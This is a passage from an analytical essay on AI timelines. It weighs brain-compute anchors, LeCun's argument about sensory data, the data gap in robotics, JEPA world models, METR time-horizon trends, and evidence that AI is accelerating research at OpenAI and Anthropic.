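Companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their models. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and describes xAI's statements about Grok 4 as often vague. Developers may also have trained larger models without saying so. But only a very large error would change the result. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

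The simplest version of the argument, that AI will reach human level once its training uses as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, is wrong. AI passed that threshold before Grok 4, yet models newer than Grok 4 still trail people by nearly 40 points at understanding everyday scenes.

Cotra's lifetime anchor has not failed in the same way, because her median for it, 10²⁸ FLOP, is 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would reach her median around the spring of 2027. If they pass it and nothing transformative follows, the anchor will be much harder to defend, especially because algorithms have improved since 2020.

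The remaining gaps may exist because models train mostly on text, while a child's brain uses much of its computation for seeing and moving. But if the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, even 1% of Grok 4's training compute equals five lifetimes of brain computation. If the brain does 10¹⁷, the same 1% is only a twentieth of a lifetime, and the explanation becomes plausible for sight. It can't explain failures that come from missing touch sensors, because more computing can't supply data that a robot never collected.

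### Algorithms and learning efficiency

The main objection to the third premise is that computers also need the right algorithms. Erdil thinks current models already use at least as much computing as a brain, and far more data. If their algorithms were as good as the brain's, they would be superhuman at everything. So the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, most likely the old and vital ones such as perception and movement. It doesn't have better ones for every task, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them. The inference would be much weaker if Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power turned out to be too low.

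Moravec's side can reply that cheap computing helps researchers find good algorithms and show that they work. Narayanan gives an example, though he is arguing against Moravec's paradox. Researchers had most of the ideas behind deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks, in the 1980s, but computer vision improved dramatically only around 2012, after they began to train the networks on graphics processors. In 2005, the field was held back mostly by a lack of computing power, although an observer would have thought it needed a new algorithm.

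The example shows that more computing power can solve a problem that looks conceptual, but only if the necessary ideas already exist. Nobody knows whether today's ideas are enough for dexterous hands or for learning from a few examples.

People's ability to learn from little experience supports the same objection, but the reply is different. A model may need hundreds of lifetimes of computing to learn what a person learns in one, but developers only have to train it once. Moravec noted that each copy of a program is "born" fully educated, while every child has to start again. Inefficient learning is therefore practical if the model can get enough training data. That is harder for robots, because they can't download a billion hours of touch data.

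### Energy

Machines also use far more energy than brains. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 32 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 released 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide, assuming 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. That implies about 310 million kilowatt-hours, or about 56,000 times the brain's total. Since Grok 4 did about 500 times as much computing as the brain, its hardware used roughly 110 times as much energy per operation.

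This matters for the pace of progress, because fivefold growth every year can't continue for long without many new power stations. It is a weaker objection to human-level AI itself. Erdil rates Nvidia's H100 chip as similar to the brain in raw computing power, and one version draws up to 700 watts. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about ten cents an hour, much less than a worker's wage, although the chip itself is expensive. Such a chip would be harder to use in a mobile robot, because it would drain the battery and give off as much heat as a small electric heater. The robot could connect to a computer elsewhere, but with some delay.

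### Bounds instead of dates

Defenders of the anchors agree with many of these objections. Carlsmith says his estimates don't imply that AI as capable as the brain is coming soon. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts that Cotra's method treats computing power as the only major obstacle, when it probably isn't. Training data may be hard to get, and some tasks may be impossible to learn by trial and error. A breakthrough in algorithms could also bring AI much sooner than the method suggests.

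Karnofsky uses the anchors to rule out extreme views. By 2060, on Cotra's projections, developers will be able to afford nearly any training run that anyone has thought necessary, and they will have had decades to work on other obstacles. He gives transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He would find it hard to understand an estimate for 2060 below 25% or above 75%.

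This is a reasonable use of the method, and it counts against the view that human-level AI is centuries away because computers are too weak. But the bounds are too loose to settle most current disagreements. The Metaculus forecasters' median of 2032 for the first general AI and the expert panel's median of 2050 can both be consistent with everything known about the brain's computing power.

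## The argument from sensory data

More computing power helps only if a model has the right data. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award and helped invent the networks behind modern computer vision, thinks text is the wrong data. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, then left in November 2025 to found AMI, a company that builds world models, which predict how a scene will change. AMI raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round, so LeCun now has a financial stake in the argument as well as a reputational one.

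The argument has three premises:

1. Young children learn most of what they know about the world by watching it and acting in it.
2. By the age of four, a child has received at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text.
3. Text leaves out much of what that sensory data contains.

LeCun concludes that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text" (quoted in the blog post *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*). People who repeat the argument usually skip the third premise, though the conclusion depends more on that premise than on the second.

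### Redoing the sum

LeCun gave the best-known version of the sum in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he put the capacity of the optic nerves at about 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 = 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds

5.8 × 10⁷ × 20,000,000 = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

For the text, he took 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child came out about 50 times ahead.

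The figure of 20 megabytes a second is probably too high. According to Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, LeCun multiplied two million nerve fibres (a million for each eye) by 10 bytes, or 80 bits, a second. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed moving natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and found that cells averaged only 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on their type. They estimated 875,000 bits a second for the whole retina, which has about 100,000 fibres, or 8.75 bits per fibre. At that rate, two million human fibres would carry about 2.2 megabytes a second, and the child's total would fall to about 10¹⁴ bytes.

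Other estimates are both higher and lower. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the limit for one optic nerve at 100 megabits a second or less, assuming that strong stimuli drive every fibre hard. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, estimates that 1 megabit a second leaves the retina and only 10,000 bits a second reach the main input layer of the visual cortex.

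| Estimate | Rate per second | Bytes in 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's earlier figure | 20 megabytes | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Zheng and Meister, upper limit for one eye | 100 megabits | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Koch and colleagues, scaled up to two human eyes | 17.5 megabits | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| LeCun's later figure | 1 megabyte | 6 × 10¹³ |
| *The restless brain*, leaving the retina | 1 megabit | 7 × 10¹² |
| *The restless brain*, reaching the visual cortex | 10,000 bits | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

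LeCun has cut his figure for the eyes by a factor of 20, to about 1 megabyte a second, and raised his figure for the text by a factor of five, to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which he says would take a person 400,000 years to read. These changes eliminate the 50-fold lead. Most published estimates for the eyes are between 1 and 10 megabits a second. At those rates, a four-year-old has received between about a fourteenth and three-quarters as much data as the text contains.

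So "exceeds" should be "is roughly comparable to", and even that is wrong if the relevant quantity is the amount of data that reaches the visual cortex. A weaker comparison holds under all of these changes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate that a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20, between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of what a large language model trains on. People learn to talk and reason from very little language, so something else must make up the difference. Candidates include sensory data, evolved expectations and better learning methods, but the calculation doesn't show which is responsible.

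### Counting bytes and counting lessons

Bytes measure storage, which is a poor guide to how much there is to learn. A child who stares at the ceiling for an hour receives billions of bytes and learns almost nothing from most of them. Text is redundant too. A computer typically stores a character of English in eight bits, but Zheng and Meister use a figure of about one bit of information per character, because readers can usually guess the next letter.

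According to Le, LeCun replies that models need redundancy. In self-supervised learning, software hides part of the data and trains the model to predict it from the rest. If the hidden part were unrelated to the visible part, the model would have nothing to learn. This is a good answer to the complaint that redundant video is useless, but it also means that LeCun can't treat every byte as a separate lesson, as the original 50-to-1 comparison seems to.

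Zheng and Meister's main finding is a harder problem for the second premise. They estimate that people's senses gather about 10⁹ bits a second, while everything people do with that information amounts to about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, produces two words a second, which is 10 bits at five characters a word and one bit a character. Their figures for other activities are mostly of the same order, with 39 for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. A child learning at 10 bits a second for 16,000 hours would take in 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of the text.

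*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, defines this rate as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person removes each second. In a typing test, the choice of key counts, but the force of the keystroke doesn't. The rate therefore measures deliberate action, and Xie and Alanwar cite a published objection that it misses the unconscious control of movement, which may carry most of the information a person processes. For example, a child learning to walk does a lot that the typing test wouldn't measure.

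Zheng and Meister anticipate the reply that the brain learns unconsciously from everything it sees. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. The kittens saw lines with orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of 180, and learning this perfectly provides only log₂(180/40), or about two bits, of information.

That seems right for the overall statistics of a scene, but children also learn how cloth folds and what a dog looks like from behind, and nobody has shown that this comes to only a few bits. A learner can also store information at a low rate and still need a great deal of data. For example, "this coin lands heads 60% of the time" takes only a few characters to write down, but it takes hundreds of tosses to be confident of it.

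### People born blind

LeCun's calculation is almost entirely about sight, so people born blind are an obvious test of it. The only set of estimates that Xie and Alanwar found for all the main senses dates from the 1980s. The estimates are 10⁷ bits a second for sight, 10⁶ for touch, 10⁵ each for hearing and smell, and 10³ for taste. On those figures, a child born blind receives about 90% less sensory data than a sighted one, but blind children don't grow up anywhere near 90% less intelligent.

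Blind people also learn a surprising amount about how things look. Xie and Alanwar review studies in which people born blind largely agreed with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals, with colour the main exception. Blind adults may not know what colour an animal is, but they understand as well as sighted adults why objects have the colours they do. They learned this through language, and a model trained only on text recovers part of the same knowledge.

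This counts strongly against any version of the argument that depends on the *amount* of data. It is weaker evidence against the first premise, because blindness removes only one source of grounding. A blind child still learns about gravity by dropping cups, climbing stairs and pouring water. LeCun himself holds that intelligence needs "some grounding in some reality", and he allows that a simulated reality might be enough.

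Philosophers and language researchers have argued longest about the third premise, that text leaves too much out. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a shared codebook. Text contains the numbers and the relations between them, so a model can learn that "elm" belongs near "beech", but the contents of the entries come from the senses. An older comparison is to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Opponents of the premise reply that the relations between words may carry most of the meaning, so a learner with enough of them can work out much of the rest.

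One result that Xie and Alanwar cite supports the reply. A language model trained mainly on text compressed small patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the standard PNG format. Compressing data well requires predicting it well, so what the model learned from text helped somewhat with predicting pixels. But predicting the next pixel from its neighbours is very different from predicting that a bottle will tip over.

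Whether text leaves out too much probably depends on the task. Thousands of written descriptions cover what happens when someone drops a glass, but hardly anyone has written down how far to tilt a kettle as it empties, because people who can do it don't need to read about it.

### Models that already train on pictures

LeCun's conclusion is about text alone, but the leading models in the tests of sight and hearing also take in images, and some take in sound and video. Read literally, his argument rules out a kind of system that few developers now rely on to reach AGI.

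According to The Next Web, LeCun also makes a stronger claim, that a model which turns images into tokens and mixes them with text still misses most of how the physical world works. The earlier results on sight are mixed evidence for this. Enlarging the pictures hardly reduced models' mistakes about depth, which fits his view. But Qwen improved greatly on children's puzzles, apparently without a new way of encoding images, which should have been difficult if tokens were the obstacle.

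Xie and Alanwar found one reason why adding pictures to the training data may not be enough. They trained a robot model on examples in which a visual tag identified the task in every frame. The model never learned to use the tag, because the written instruction already identified the task. A model can also learn to rely on the picture and ignore the instruction. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, one robot model did as instructed in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout of the objects also identified the task, it learned to rely on the layout, and when the researchers changed the instruction, it followed the new one in 0% of trials. Training rewards a model for getting the answer by whatever route is easiest, so if the text in a dataset usually reveals the answer, the model can learn to make little use of the pictures.

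### Training on what a baby sees

The most direct way to test LeCun's first premise on machines is to train them on a child's experience. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) did this in *EgoBabyVLM*, using 863 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of infants and toddlers, and the speech the cameras picked up. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained one kind of model to match images with the words that went with them and another to write captions.

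The test had about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar. Guessing would score 50%. Lin and colleagues drew the words from each model's own training data so that models with small vocabularies wouldn't be at a disadvantage. They also trained the same models on three other datasets of similar size.

| Training data | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras | 53.6% | 50.5% |
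| Adults' first-person video | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models learned almost no language from the infants' video. Ready-made models with far more training scored between 79% and 93%.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the words match the pictures. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent may say "let's find your shoes" while the child looks at the cat. To test this explanation, they deliberately paired captions with the wrong photographs. The matching model's score fell only slightly, from 66.5% to 64.6%, with half the captions shuffled, then to 61.2% with three-quarters shuffled and 48.8% with all of them shuffled. The model could tolerate many wrong captions as long as some were right. So either the infants' video contains few moments when the words clearly match the picture,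 or the model couldn't detect them.

The comparison doesn't clearly show that babies learn far more efficiently than machines, though Lin and colleagues come close to saying so. At LeCun's rate of 16,000 waking hours in four years, 863 hours is about eleven weeks, and eleven-week-old babies don't understand nouns and grammar either. A fair test of efficiency would need something like the 10,000 hours or more that a talking toddler has had.

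The comparison between datasets is better evidence, because similar amounts of data produced different results. It suggests that current methods depend on human labelling. A child gets help that the recordings don't capture, such as by following a parent's gaze or pointing at something to hear its name. Lin and colleagues suggest building such cues into future models.

The results for vision alone were much better. A vision encoder trained on the infants' video averaged about 51 on object-recognition tests, compared with about 2 for guessing and about 76 for standard encoders. So the video contained a lot that a machine could learn, but the models couldn't connect it to words. That partly supports LeCun, who has long argued for learning from raw video first.

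### The robot data gap

Developers can at least find data for sight and hearing, because people have put billions of photographs and videos online for others to enjoy. Nobody uploads recordings of the pressure on their fingertips. There is no standard format for recording touch, as Brooks complained, and few people own a device that could record it.

Video doesn't fill the gap, because it shows what a hand did but not the forces it applied. It also lacks the motor commands a robot would need to do the same thing. Those commands differ from one robot to another, so data from a two-fingered gripper is only partly useful for a five-fingered hand.

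Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts the shortage of robot data at about 100,000 years in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025). According to a summary of one of his talks on NYU's website, that is how long a person would need to take in the words and images used to train large vision-language models. Robots have nothing comparable. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he describes what they do have as a thin slice of good real-world data, especially for handling objects.

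A fleet can collect data in parallel, so the wait could be much shorter than the figure. Ten thousand robots working day and night would record 100,000 years of experience in ten years. The estimate assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model does. People learn to use their hands with far less, and a robot that starts from a model trained on images and text can already recognize a mug. The gap is best read as a measure of how far robotics is from being able to repeat the approach that worked for language models.

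Researchers are trying to close it in several ways, each with its own weakness:

- **Simulation** lets thousands of virtual robots practise at once, faster than real time. But the software has to get friction and soft materials right. A simulated mug that is always dry teaches a robot to squeeze too gently for a wet one.
- **Teleoperation**, in which people control robots remotely, records real forces and real commands. It is slow, since an hour of an operator's work gives an hour of data at best.
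- **Human video** is plentiful, and larger models seem to make better use of it, but it leaves out forces.

Goldberg prefers a fourth method, which is to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collect data while they work. The Robot Report contrasts his view with that of Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who expect large-scale training to produce humanoid butlers and surgeons within a few years. All three have a commercial interest in the dispute. Goldberg also works with Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, and Musk and Huang sell robots and chips.

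Goldberg's method has a clear precedent in language, where people produced the data because writing was useful, long before anyone trained a model on it. But paying jobs for robots are narrow. A robot that sorted parcels for a million hours would learn a lot about handling cardboard but little about other tasks, such as peeling an orange.

### How a world model learns

LeCun's alternative to predicting words is to predict what happens next in the world. He says that he and his colleagues tried for about ten years to do this in the obvious way, by training models to draw the next frames of a video, without success. A language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but no one can list every possible next frame, so a model that has to produce a single picture blends the possibilities. If a ball could roll left or right, the picture with the smallest average error has a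 faint ball on each side.

The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids drawing anything. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) describes the version for video:

1. Software hides part of a clip, such as the region where a falling bottle is about to land. Call the visible part x and the hidden part y.
2. An encoder, E, turns x into vectors that describe what is there.
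3. A second encoder, E′, turns y into vectors in the same way.
4. A predictor, P, receives E(x) and a label z that identifies the hidden part. It predicts the vectors for y.
5. Training adjusts E and P to reduce the error, which is the distance between P(E(x), z) and E′(y).

Because the model is scored on vectors, not pixels, the encoders can leave out unpredictable details, such as each droplet's position, and keep the fact that the bottle falls.

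If both encoders produced the same vector for every clip, the method's error would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. JEPA guards against it by treating the two encoders differently, typically by making E′ a slowly updated copy of E that training doesn't adjust directly. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, finds that this makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

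Another weakness is that the standard model makes a single prediction of where the rolling ball will go, which may fall somewhere between left and right, a difference that a robot can't ignore. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes predicting a probability distribution over future vectors instead. This addresses the problem in principle but brings back some of the difficulty that JEPA was designed to avoid.

### What world models have done so far

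The best evidence comes from Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025), published while LeCun worked there. Meta first trained the model to predict the next part of a video, using more than a million hours of internet video. It then added only 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, so that the model could also predict the result of a movement. The robot plans by predicting where different movements would lead and choosing the one that ends closest to the goal. It picked up and moved objects in places it had not trained in.

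*World Models* (2026), another survey, gives the model's scores on two video tests. The model correctly classified 77.3% of short clips of people doing things with objects. When predicting the next action in kitchen videos, it had the right one among its five best guesses about 40% of the time. The survey gives no human baseline for either score, so the scores don't show how close the model is to human performance.

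Sixty-two hours is tiny compared with 100,000 years, and this is probably the best reason to think the robot data gap is smaller than it sounds. But the robot only had to grasp and move things, and people supplied the intermediate goals. To make coffee, it would have to work out those goals itself. LeCun said in the podcast interview that nobody knew how to train a system to plan at several levels of detail, from "go to the airport" down to individual muscle movements.

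The same result is a problem for LeCun's comparison. V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. If the amount of visual data were what mattered, the model should understand the physical world better than a child does, and it plainly doesn't, since a robot using it needs help to plan a few grasps. Internet video differs from what a child sees, and the model couldn't choose where to look or touch anything while it learned. Those differences might explain the gap, but they concern the kind of data and how a learner uses it, and they apply as much to a company that trains on video as to one that trains on text.

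There is less evidence from 2026. LeCun told an audience in Paris that AMI's video models can detect physically impossible events on screen, but The Next Web's report gives no test scores. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which vision models trained without any language matched those trained with captions. That supports the idea of learning from raw images, but it doesn't show that predicting vectors is the only way to do it. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 works partly from generated pictures, though LeCun had advised anyone interested in human-level AI to give up on generative models.

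In the podcast interview he also said that language models "can't really reason" and lacked persistent memory. He was right about memory, as GPT-5 later scored zero for storing memories on the Hendrycks measure. But it did fairly well at reasoning about new problems, so he was too pessimistic about reasoning, which turned out to need much less experience of the physical world than he thought.

### What the argument implies for dates

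According to The Next Web, LeCun gave no date for human-level AI in his Paris talk, and his argument doesn't imply one. He argues that one particular approach can't produce it. How long the alternative takes depends on whether world models improve as quickly as language models did.

How much this argument affects other forecasts depends on what they predict. A system that automates coding or AI research works almost entirely with text, so LeCun could be entirely right and the AI Futures Project could still be right about 2027. The argument matters more for forecasts about desk work, because they assume a model that can judge how far away something is or whether it will fit through a door. If better training on pictures fixes those errors, as it seems to have fixed many of the mistakes on children's puzzles, the delay in automating desk work may be short.

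The argument matters most for robots, because nobody has yet collected the data they need, and a faster chip or a larger language model does little by itself to change that. Holson's earliest date for home robots, around 2032, leaves about six years to collect it. If something like V-JEPA 2's 62 hours per robot is enough for ordinary chores as well as simple grasps, six years is plenty. If robots need a hundredth of Goldberg's 100,000 years, a thousand of them would have to work around the clock for a year, which is expensive but well within the means of the companies involved. The data gap pushes human-level physical work into the 2040s or beyond only if robots need most of the 100,000 years, with a wide variety of tasks and a good sense of touch.

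## The argument from fast progress and automated AI research

The robot data gap looks so large partly because people would have to close it, at the speed at which people do research. The main argument for short timelines is that AI systems will soon do much of that research themselves. It has four premises:

1. AI's measured capabilities are growing exponentially, which means that they keep doubling in about the same length of time.
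2. This growth will continue for at least a few more years.
3. AI will therefore soon do much of the work of AI research.
4. Automated research will then quickly close the remaining gaps between machines and people, including those in perception and robotics.

Someone could accept that AI will automate most AI research by 2028 and still expect robots to take decades to match people, because senses and bodies come into the argument only at the last step.

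### How METR measures a time horizon

The evidence for exponential growth comes mainly from METR's time horizons, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
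2. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a code editor, tries each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes people.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points make k about 0.58. The curve predicts success on 63% of two-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. It also gives a horizon of about seven seconds at 99% success, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because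 measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours and always failed at another third, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance at every task of that length.

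The original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. METR (2026) repeated the long-run calculation with more tasks and got 196 days, or just over six months.

The newest measurements are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take humans instead of measuring it. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

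In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### One extrapolation at two speeds

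If the horizon doubles every d months, the time it takes to grow from 12 hours to H hours is

d × log₂(H/12) months

The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Task length for a person | Doublings needed | Date if doubling every 4 months | Date if doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | 1.7 | September 2026 | February 2027 |
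| A working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |

The dates depend less on the starting horizon than on the doubling time. If the true horizon in February was 5.3 hours, every date moves five to eight months later. If it was 66 hours, the dates move 10 to 17 months earlier.

The required success rate affects the forecast about as much as the doubling time does. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly 11 times its 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If later models have the same gap, they would reach 80% success on year-long tasks in September 2029 at the faster rate and May 2032 at the slower one.

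The arithmetic does not show that the doubling will continue. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and it has seen no slowdown. But growth that later levels off also looks exponential at first, so this is weak evidence about 2030. One reason to expect slower growth is that developers have been shifting more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. They cannot keep raising that share once it makes up most of their spending.

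### Screens, video and driving

All of these dates apply to software tasks, which a text-only system can do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) made similar estimates for other kinds of work, using existing benchmarks:

| Domain | 50% time horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
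| Using a computer by looking at the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's software) | Roughly similar, in a preliminary version | About 0.6 doublings a year |

METR cautions that any single benchmark gives a noisy result, but the gap between software and computer use is large. If the horizon for software is 100 minutes, the horizon for clicking through menus and forms is between one and two and a half minutes. Epoch AI reports that on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people took a median of 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best systems at the time had a success rate of a little over 40%.

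A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, computer use stays about two years behind software; if every seven months, three to four years. So weaker sight delays this sort of desk work by a few years at most, if the growth rates are similar.

The results for video are harder to interpret. The preliminary version of the comparison gave video understanding about the same horizon as software. But when people answer a question about an hour-long video, they probably spend most of their time watching it, whereas a model can process the whole recording at once. A long horizon on video questions therefore doesn't mean that a model handles difficult scenes well.

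Driving is the only physical task in the comparison, and it improved most slowly, with one doubling every 20 months. At that rate a hundredfold improvement takes 11 years, compared with just over two years at the four-month rate. One company's driving software is a small sample, and driving is unusual because rare mistakes can kill people. However, Tesla already had a large fleet on the road, which most robot makers lack, so a household robot could easily improve even more slowly.

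### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project does not simply extend METR's line. The model that AI Futures Project published in December 2025 works in stages:

1. It projects effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.
2. It uses METR's measurements to estimate how much effective compute a model needs to reach a given time horizon.
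3. The forecasters choose the horizon at which they think AI could take over coding, and the model finds when effective compute will be high enough.
4. As AI does more of the coding and later more of the choosing of experiments, algorithms improve faster. That raises effective compute sooner, and the later milestones come closer together.

The milestone for coding is the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo defines as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the first quarter of 2026, his median forecast for reaching it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

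The choice of horizon for the Automated Coder is a judgement. Requiring tasks of a working year instead of a working month adds 3.6 doublings, which take 14 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. Clean tasks with automatic scoring also leave out much of a software engineer's job, such as finding out what a colleague wants.

The forecast is also sensitive to how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In December 2025, the group moved its dates later, largely because it had become less optimistic about this early speed-up. This sensitivity is also why METR's report on Anthropic moved the dates so much earlier.

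### What the companies measure

OpenAI gives the most detailed public figures on research by AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates differ widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

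The agents are also expensive. At list prices, the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. HLMI has to be cheaper than human labour, so a research agent would need to cost less, or do much more, to count towards it.

These success rates are far below what METR's benchmark suggests. A model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed at well over half of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents succeeded at less than half. Naam makes the same comparison for an 80% success rate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Forecasts based on METR's trend give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

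Part of this gap comes from how METR measures the time people take. Its contractors start without background on a task, and Naam says an expert with that background may be up to ten times faster. If this explains a full factor of ten, the remaining gap is a factor of three or four, which two more doublings would close. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

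OpenAI's own table suggests faster growth on longer tasks. Agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than at two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). Unless the mix of tasks changed a lot, the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate at least doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones. Agents with low success rates are still useful to a researcher who can discard the failures, but those failures are a bigger obstacle to research without people.

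### Anthropic's doubled pace

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

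The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 this number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It includes three models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with less and less human help.)

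METR attributes most of the increase, perhaps 80%, to AI, though with considerable uncertainty. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

There are several reasons for caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Anthropic may have just been catching up with its rivals. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This is consistent with METR's finding on training compute, since a company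 can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warns that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company says it did so to avoid helping other developers go faster.

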